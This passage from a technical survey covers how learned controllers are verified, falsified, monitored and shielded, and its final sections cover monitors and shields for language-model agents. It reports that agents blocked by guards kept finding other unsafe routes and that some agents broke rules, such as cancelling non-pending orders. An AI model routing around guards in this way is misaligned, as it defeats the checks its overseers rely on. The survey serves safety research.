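Most learned controllers are neural networks that read real-valued measurements, so there are too many states to list. (In a finite grid world, one can run the network in every cell and build the product as before.) One alternative is to compute sets of states instead of single runs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the basic loop, which starts with a set that contains every possible initial state, computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach one step later, and repeats from the new set. If none of these sets touches the danger zone, the controller is safe up to the last step computed.

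The computed sets are usually too large, and the excess can grow quickly. Suppose the docking robot starts between 0.8 and 1 metre from its docking point and its controller halves the distance at each step. A crude method first computes that the robot moves between 0.4 and 0.5 metres, then subtracts this range from the range of starting distances, ignoring that the longer moves start from farther away.

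| Steps taken | True range of distances (metres) | Computed range (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.1 to 0.125 | −0.225 to 0.45 |

By step 3, the method can't rule out that the robot has driven past its docking point. After ten steps, the computed range is about 11.5 metres wide, while the true range is narrower than a millimetre. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) contrasts this step-by-step approach with a *symbolic* one, which analyses several steps together and so tracks how the quantities depend on each other. The symbolic approach gives tighter sets but has to solve larger problems.

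*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the best overview of current tools. It reports the results of an annual friendly competition. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The table shows results for three of them, with run times in seconds where the tool proved the requirement.

| Task | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
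| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Drive a simple car to a target | 4 | 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 5 s | 33.4 | 3,466 | No proof |
| Keep a double pendulum within limits | 4 | 1 s | No proof | 67.3 | 824.7 |
| Dock a spacecraft within a speed limit | 4 | 40 s | No proof | No result | No proof |

The quadrotor result is impressive for a system with twelve variables, but it covers only five seconds of flight. CROWN-Reach had to split the initial states into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach succeeded only when the range of each initial position and velocity was a hundredth as wide. All the networks have at most a thousand neurons and at most five hidden layers.

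The number of variables isn't a reliable guide to difficulty. The spacecraft has only four, but its speed limit depends nonlinearly on its distance from the target, and nobody has solved that benchmark yet. Balancing a pole on a cart also takes four variables, and the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so errors can build up over many steps. CORA proved this benchmark only after shrinking the range of each initial value to 40 per cent of its width.

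Training also makes a large difference to how long verification takes. One benchmark has two networks of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle. The first was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the second was trained on whole sets of nearby states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. It therefore probably makes sense to plan for verification before training a controller.

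Methods that use parallel hardware should help reduce the run times. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports that, over a horizon of ten steps, its method computes reachable sets about 100 times faster than an established method and almost as tightly.

These benchmarks test whether a system avoids a region or reaches one in time, which LTL or a real-time logic can express. A counting property would add little difficulty over the same horizon. The tool could keep a separate set for each automaton state and split a set whenever p is true in one part of it and false in another. For "p at every second step", it only needs to check every second set. The finite horizon is a bigger limitation. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, notes that the growing errors prevent these methods from giving guarantees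 for unlimited time.

### Certificates for runs without end

A **certificate** is a function on the states that proves something about all future steps through conditions on a single step. One can prove safety by finding a function that is negative at every initial state, positive at every unsafe state, and stays negative after any step from a state where it is negative. Then no run from an initial state ever reaches an unsafe state.

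In a random environment, certificates usually involve *supermartingales*, quantities whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, introduced the first such certificate for all omega-regular properties. It handles conditions of the form "if A happens infinitely often, so does B". The function W must never be negative, and it must meet two conditions on each step, given that B isn't happening now:

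- If A is happening, the expected value of W falls by at least some fixed amount.
- Otherwise, the expected value of W doesn't rise.

When B happens, W may rise again. If A happened infinitely often but B stopped happening, W would keep falling on average forever, which is impossible because W is never negative.

Suppose the delivery robot works at most 20 cells from the counter. When it carries an object, each move takes it one cell closer with probability 0.9, and otherwise it slips and stays where it is. Let A be "carrying an object" and B be "delivering". A suitable W is the distance to the counter while the robot carries an object, 0 when it delivers, and 20 when it is empty-handed. W falls by 0.9 per move on average while the robot carries an object. It stays at 20 while the robot is empty-handed and can't rise at a pickup, because the robot is never more than 20 cells away. So with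 probability 1, every pickup eventually leads to a delivery. This is a liveness property, which nobody could establish from a finite log.

For a property that involves counting, the certificate is a function on the product, which amounts to one function for each state of the automaton. Any omega-regular property reduces to several conditions of this form, so properties that LTL cannot express again require no new method.

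Finding a certificate is the hard part. Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, extended the idea to properties that hold with at least a given probability. Their tool sets up polynomials with unknown coefficients and uses a solver to find the coefficients. It took 0.35 to 172 seconds to prove that properties of one-dimensional random walks each hold with probability at least 0.9999. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) gives upper as well as lower bounds on the probability, and its tool solved five small control problems in 0.7 to 13 seconds. All these systems are tiny, and Henzinger and colleagues cover only polynomial controllers, not neural networks.

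Certificates for neural policies so far mainly cover simpler requirements. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) considers policies that must reach a target while avoiding a danger zone. One network learns the certificate, and a verifier checks it at grid points, using a bound on how quickly the networks' outputs can change between them. If the check fails, the verifier refines the grid or returns counterexamples for more training.

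| State variables | Result for policies with three hidden layers of 128 neurons |
|---|---|
| 2 | Probability bounds up to 99.9999%, in under 3 minutes on average |
| 3 | Bounds up to 99.99% or 99.9999%, depending on the task, within 10 minutes |
| 4 | Bounds up to 99.99% within 90 minutes, in 5 of 10 attempts |

Four variables are already difficult because a grid with 100 points per variable needs 10,000 points for two variables and 100 million for four. The training loop may also change the policy, so the proof applies to the final policy and not necessarily to the original one.

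Failing to find a certificate doesn't show that the controller violates the requirement, because some controllers meet it without having a certificate of the chosen kind. Abate and Ichtchenko closed this gap in theory for properties that hold with probability 1, but only when the states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, which rules out a robot's real-valued positions.

Reinforcement learning might make the search for a certificate easier. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that subtracting a policy's value function from a constant gives a certificate, provided the rewards are suitable and the policy meets some conditions. Training already involves estimating value functions, so one could train first and then check the conditions. The experiments used only finite grid worlds, where exact methods work anyway, so it's too early to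 tell how well the approach scales.

### Checking an extracted automaton

Some neural networks read a sequence and accept or reject it. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, check such networks against any DFA, so the specification may count. They combine model checking with L\*, the algorithm that learns a DFA from queries:

1. L\* queries the network and proposes a DFA.
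2. A model checker looks for a trace that the proposed DFA accepts and the specification rejects.
3. If it finds one, the network classifies that trace. If the network accepts it, the network violates the specification. If not, the trace goes back to L\* as a counterexample.
4. If there is no such trace, random tests look for traces that the network accepts and the proposed DFA rejects. Any such trace also goes back to L\*. If the tests find none, the method reports that the network satisfies the specification.

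The method checks the DFA before it is accurate, because even a rough one may point to a real mistake. Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared the method with random testing alone and with extracting a full DFA before checking it. They used 138 specifications for networks trained on random DFAs with up to 30 states.

| | Property-directed | Random testing | Extract, then check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (seconds) | 21 | 92 | 444 |
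| Cases in which it found a mistake | 109 | 122 | 30 |
| Average length of the bad trace | 11 | 111 | 7 |
| Average number of queries | 28,318 | 286,063 | 3,701,916 |

Short bad traces are easier to understand, and the DFA can show how to extend them. In one case, the network wrongly accepted the sequence a, b, c, e, e. The first four letters formed a loop in the DFA, and the network made the same mistake when the researchers repeated them any number of times up to 100. They found similar loops for 81 of the 109 mistakes.

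The property-directed method is better at finding faults in a learned controller than at ruling them out. Any bad trace it returns is certain to be a real violation, because the network has accepted it. A result of "satisfied" is only statistical and depends on the test distribution, as L\*'s random tests do. Random testing found mistakes in 13 more cases, so this method missed at least that many. Khmelnitsky and colleagues also left the study of networks that act in an environment to future work.

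### What a proof shows

A proof concerns a model of the controller, a model of the environment and a specification, each of which has been written by people or learned. Its value as evidence of safety depends on all three.

If the specification is learned from the controller's own runs, proving that the controller meets it shows that the controller behaves consistently, but not that it is safe. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, learn logical rules from a trained agent's behaviour and measure how well the rules match what the agent does. Rules learned from a reckless agent could match its behaviour perfectly. Proving that a controller follows such rules still has some use. It shows that a pattern found in the logged runs holds in all runs of the model, and repeating the check after retraining can reveal that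 the behaviour has changed.

A specification learned from an expert's labels or demonstrations is at least meant as a requirement, but if it is mistaken, a controller proved to meet it may still behave wrongly. If Roy and Huang's learner had stopped at its earlier hypothesis, G(pickup → F X deliver), a controller that picks up two objects before delivering either would pass the check.

Mistakes that make a specification too strict are easier to notice than those that make it too permissive. When the specification is too strict, the model checker returns a run that it forbids, and the user can see that the run is acceptable. If the specification is too permissive, the check succeeds and returns no run to inspect. Training can make this problem worse when it rewards the controller for satisfying the learned specification, because the easiest way to satisfy it may be one the expert would have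 rejected.

Even when the specification is right, whether a controller meets it can depend on how the environment is modeled. In the competition's single-pendulum benchmark, the controller must bring the pendulum's angle into a given range within half a second and keep it there for another half second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the controller does this if the network updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously. Under that assumption the same controller fails, and a simulation from one corner of the initial set misses the range. Both results are correct for their own models, but neither applies directly to a real pendulum, because the benchmark also sets friction to 0 and gravity to 1.

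For the delivery robot, the equivalent assumptions might be that a wheel slips on at most one move in ten and that the gripper sensor is always right. A model checker does not check these assumptions. If the floor is more slippery than the model allows, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the robot, and someone has to notice this while the robot is running.

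## Testing, monitoring and correcting a learned controller as it runs

The networks in the verification competition have at most a thousand neurons, whereas a language model that operates software tools has billions of parameters. Engineers generally don't expect to prove that a controller of that size meets its specification. They search for bad runs before deployment, monitor the controller while it runs, and override it when it is about to break a rule. These methods use only the controller's outputs, so its size hardly matters. They still require a specification, but one that LTL cannot express is often easier to handle with these methods than in a proof.

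### Searching for a violation

Falsification searches for an input that drives a formula's robustness below zero, treating the controller and a simulation of the machine as a single black box. If the search succeeds, the last run violates the formula, at least in the simulation.

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results from the competition's falsification category. In one benchmark, a neural network controls the position of a levitating magnet. If the magnet strays too far from its reference position, it must return to within a set tolerance in 2 seconds and stay there for 1 second. The tolerance is a small constant plus a percentage of the reference value. Each tool had ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations.

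With a tolerance of 3 per cent, random inputs produced a violation in all ten trials, after 39 simulations on average. With a tolerance of 4 per cent, random inputs produced no violations in 15,000 simulations, but a tool called ForeSee found one in nine of ten trials, after 326 simulations on average. In a variant with simpler inputs, a tool that uses GPT-5 to suggest the next input found a violation in all ten trials.

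ForeSee is designed for formulas that mix signals on different scales. Suppose the requirement is "if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute, the speed stays below 35". To violate it, the engine must stay below 3,000 and the speed must reach 35. If the engine peaks at 4,000 and the speed at 30, the robustness is the larger of 1,000 and 5. Driving faster doesn't change this number, so the robustness doesn't guide the search toward higher speeds. ForeSee instead works on one part of the formula at a time.

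A search that finds no violation is hard to interpret. In another benchmark, a recurrent network controls a steam condenser, and no tool that was tried on it found a violation. The controller may be correct, or the bad inputs may be rare. The tool Part-X estimates the share of possible inputs that cause a violation. For a requirement on the spacing of five cars, it found no violations and gave an upper bound of zero on that share at 95 per cent confidence. ForeSee found violations of the same requirement in eight of ten trials. Either the share is too small to show in the printed figure, or Part-X's statistical model missed the violating inputs.

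The competition uses only MTL and STL, but falsification would also work for some counting properties. For example, the robustness of "the distance is at most 0.1 metres at every second sample" is the smallest margin over samples 0, 2, 4 and so on.

### Three possible verdicts

A monitor runs the inferred automaton alongside the system and gives a verdict after each step. The verdict is "violated" if no continuation can satisfy the specification, "satisfied" if every continuation will, and "not yet known" otherwise. An algorithm can work out the verdict for each automaton state in advance, so the monitor only follows one transition per step. In the automaton for "p at every second step", the verdict is "violated" in the state Broken and "not yet known" in the states Due and Free, because from those two the system could still miss a later check.

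Some properties never get a verdict. The table assumes that the run could go on forever.

| Requirement | Can the verdict be "satisfied"? | Can it be "violated"? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot eventually delivers | Yes | No |
| The robot never collides | No | Yes |
| The robot checks its brakes at every second step | No | Yes |
| Every pickup is followed by a delivery, with no other pickup in between | No | Only after a second pickup |
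| The robot returns to its charger infinitely often | No | No |

A monitor can never reach either verdict on the charger requirement, because any finite beginning of a run can continue in a way that satisfies or violates it. As with logs, whether a requirement can be monitored has little to do with whether LTL can express it, since the brake requirement is outside LTL and easy to monitor.

In the fourth row, a robot that keeps an object forever never sets off the alarm unless the requirement includes a deadline.

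If the run has a definite end, the automaton can give a final verdict there. For "an even number of pickups", the monitor can give a verdict only then, because one more pickup always changes the answer.

Monitoring also works for specifications that finite automata can't express. *Comparing Trace Expressions and Linear Temporal Logic for Runtime Verification* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2016) studies *trace expressions*, which combine sequences of events using choice, interleaving, intersection and recursion. It proves that every LTL formula has a trace expression with the same three-valued verdicts, and that trace expressions can describe some sets of traces that even context-free grammars can't. Model checking against a general context-free grammar is undecidable, but a monitor checks only one run. To match calls with returns, it can keep a stack and report a violation if a return arrives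 when the stack is empty.

A monitor has to store earlier runs to check a hyperproperty. Suppose the robot turns at step 4 on Monday and at step 6 on Friday, although the orders came at the same steps on both days. Neither run is wrong on its own, so a monitor that has discarded Monday's run can't detect that the robot's movements may reveal the customer's name. The monitor also has to wait until Friday's run ends, because a later order could still make the two runs incomparable.

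For this requirement, the monitor can save memory by storing one sequence of turns for each sequence of orders. When a requirement is that every run must have a partner, storing runs doesn't help, because no finite set of runs can refute it.

### How many clean runs are enough?

The bound used for random tests with L\* also applies to a controller's runs. If each run has a probability of at least p of violating the specification, the chance that n independent runs all satisfy it is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives the smallest n that makes this bound 5 per cent or less, and the larger number needed if exactly one run violates the specification.

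| To be 95 per cent confident that violations are rarer than | Runs with no violation | Runs with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The engineer has to fix the number of runs in advance and draw them from the conditions in which the robot will work. If the engineer finds a violation and retrains the controller, the count restarts from zero, because the earlier runs came from a different controller.

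A learned specification needs its own test, such as the final one Roy and Huang run on fresh labelled traces to bound how often a learned formula is wrong. Suppose 299 of the robot's runs all satisfy the learned formula, and a person who labels another 299 runs agrees with the formula every time. We can then be 95 per cent confident that the controller violates the formula on fewer than 1 per cent of runs, and 95 per cent confident that the formula disagrees with the person on fewer than 1 per cent. Together, these bounds imply that the person would reject fewer than 2 per cent of the controller's runs, but with only 90 per cent confidence, because either test could be misleading.

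A program could push the first figure close to zero by checking a million more runs against the formula, but only more human labels can improve the second. If the person had found all 299 labelled runs acceptable, those labels alone would have given a bound of 1 per cent. The formula is useful mainly because a monitor can apply it to every later run without asking anyone.

### Predicting a violation with conformal prediction

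A bound on the average run doesn't help an operator who wants to know whether the current run is about to fail. In 2023 Lindemann and colleagues used conformal prediction to answer this question for STL. One version of their method works as follows:

1. Take any model that predicts, partway through a run, what the robustness of the whole run will be.
2. Try it on 99 new runs and record how far each prediction exceeds the true robustness.
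3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and call the 95th one C.
4. On the next run, the true robustness is at least the prediction minus C, with probability at least 95 per cent.

Suppose C is 2 centimetres for the docking robot. If the model predicts a margin of 3 centimetres, the true margin is probably at least 1 centimetre. If it predicts 1.5 centimetres, the monitor can't rule out a violation and should raise an alarm. The guarantee holds even if the prediction model is poor, but C will then be large and the monitor will raise many false alarms.

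The new run has to come from the same distribution as the 99 others. Zhao and colleagues relaxed this condition in 2024 by assuming a limit on how far the distribution can shift. In a simple case, where the shift changes the probability of any event by at most 3 percentage points, calibrating at 98 per cent instead of 95 is enough, so C becomes the 98th error. If the limit is 5 points, the required level reaches 100 per cent and no finite C is large enough. The method also requires knowing the limit, which is hard when the robot moves to a new building.

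### Replacing an unsafe action

A monitor may report a violation too late to prevent it. A **shield** checks each action the controller proposes before the robot carries it out, and replaces any action that could make a violation unavoidable.

Suppose the robot must check its brakes at every third step and may also check them at other times. LTL can't express this, but an automaton with the states Due, Free 1, Free 2 and Broken can. The robot is waiting in front of a lift, and the controller proposes that it enter. The robot can't check its brakes during the ride, which takes two steps.

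| Automaton state | What happens if the robot enters the lift | What the shield does |
|---|---|---|
| Due | It misses the check at this step | Replaces the action with a brake check |
| Free 1 | It leaves the lift in time for the next check | Allows the action |
| Free 2 | It is still in the lift when the next check is due | Replaces the action with waiting |

The robot's position and sensor readings are the same in all three rows. In Free 2, entering the lift breaks no rule at that step, so an ordinary monitor would still output "not yet known". The shield also uses a model of the lift, and predicts that the robot will miss the next check if it enters. If the robot waits, it can check its brakes at the next step and enter the lift at the following step.

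To find the unsafe actions, an algorithm combines the environment model with the automaton and marks every combination that contains Broken. It then marks each combination in which every available action could lead to a marked one, and repeats this until nothing changes. The shield forbids any action that could lead to a marked combination. Every unmarked combination has at least one safe action, so the shield can always keep the robot safe if it starts in an unmarked combination.

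This guarantee holds for any controller, including a huge neural network, but it depends on the environment model. Suppose the lift sometimes takes three steps, so that every slow ride overlaps with a brake check. If the shield's model includes slow rides, the shield never lets the robot use the lift, but if the model omits them, the shield will sometimes let the robot miss a check.

A shield that only blocks actions can also leave a robot waiting forever, because waiting breaks no safety rule. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with *language-model agents*, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. If a shield blocks a call without suggesting another, the agent may keep trying blocked calls and never finish. The paper's shield therefore also identifies calls that make progress. For example, when an agent tries to book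 a train before checking the distance, the shield blocks the booking and directs it to check the distance first.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes one study that relied on blocking alone. Guards blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents kept finding other unsafe routes. Nobody has replicated the study, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

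### When the inferred rule is wrong

A shield enforces whatever specification it is given. Suppose a learner is given runs of at most eight steps and returns an LTL formula that fits every run and requires brake checks at positions 0, 3 and 6. At position 8, the shield lets the robot enter the lift, and the robot misses the check due at position 9. The formula is too loose to require that check, so the shield's own record shows no problem.

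If no run in the log includes the lift, a learner might instead return "never enter the lift", and the shield would then block safe rides. Users will probably notice and complain, but a strict shield also prevents the runs that would show that the rule is wrong. Logs recorded under the shield will contain no lift rides either, so a learner retrained on them may return the same rule. To correct the rule, the user has to label some of the blocked actions as acceptable or switch the shield off in a simulation.

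### Rules for language-model agents

*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) revises rules written by experts, using traces that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It collects the unsafe traces that the rules miss and the safe ones they block, looks for conditions that separate the two groups, and edits the rules accordingly. For instance, it might add an exception for temporary files to a rule against destructive file operations. On 291 traces from coding agents and household robots, it removed up to 94 per cent of false alarms while still catching most unsafe traces.

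LTL can easily express these rules, since each one tests a single event and "always" applies that test at every step. Ma and colleagues point out that reading a password file and calling an outside service can each be harmless, but calling the service after reading the file may leak the password. LTL can express a ban on that sequence as G(read → G ¬call). A rule that tests only single events can enforce the ban only if its condition includes a record of the earlier read.

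Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, learn whole automata, with 7 to 43 states, from twelve public collections of agent runs. Each state represents only the agent's most recent activity, such as "search" or "edit", so the automata can't count and LTL can express them too. They used one automaton as a monitor that can stop coding agents early. It flagged failing runs with an F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms, of 0.904. However, 84.3 per cent of the runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored 0.914.

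Two other methods learn automata that could in principle count. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) learns a DFA by merging beginnings of runs that have a similar risk of failure, and its merging rule does not prevent loops that count. A neural network trained on the same events gives the warnings, and conformal calibration sets its alarm threshold to limit false alarms to about 10 per cent. The network caught between 56 and 93 per cent of failing runs, depending on the benchmark.

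The DFA helps people find out what went wrong. Huang and colleagues combined it with five LTLf rules they wrote by hand for a simulated shop, such as a rule that the agent may cancel only pending orders. Of 265 runs the benchmark counted as successes, 21 broke at least one rule. PrefixGuard doesn't block anything, so a person still has to decide what to do about a warning.

*CEDAR* (2026) learns DFAs for constraints on robots and other embodied agents from natural-language instructions, judgements about meaning and recorded runs. The DFAs could serve as shields around another controller, but the paper doesn't claim they are certified safety specifications.

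*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example outside LTL. Experts define the unsafe states, and the system learns a Markov chain of the agent's behaviour from recorded runs. It intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold, a condition that LTL can't express. In tests with household agents, asking the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent and kept 80 per cent of the original task completion. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 per cent but lowered task completion further. People still have to supply the requirement, because the system learns only the model of the agent's behaviour.

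Work that adds data to the logic also takes its rules from people, or from language models that read their documents. MENTOR translates a company's written manual into LTL and adds constraints on the details of each call. One rule allows business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available. A language model writes test traces and labels them according to the manual, and the system revises the rules until they agree with the labels or it runs out of attempts. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove the rules capture the whole manual.

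*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) monitors agents with a logic that covers both data and time. Its main finding is that the usefulness of such monitoring depends as much on what the traces record as on what the logic can express. If a log leaves out the recipient of a payment, for example, a monitor can't check whether the money went to the right person, even with a very expressive logic.
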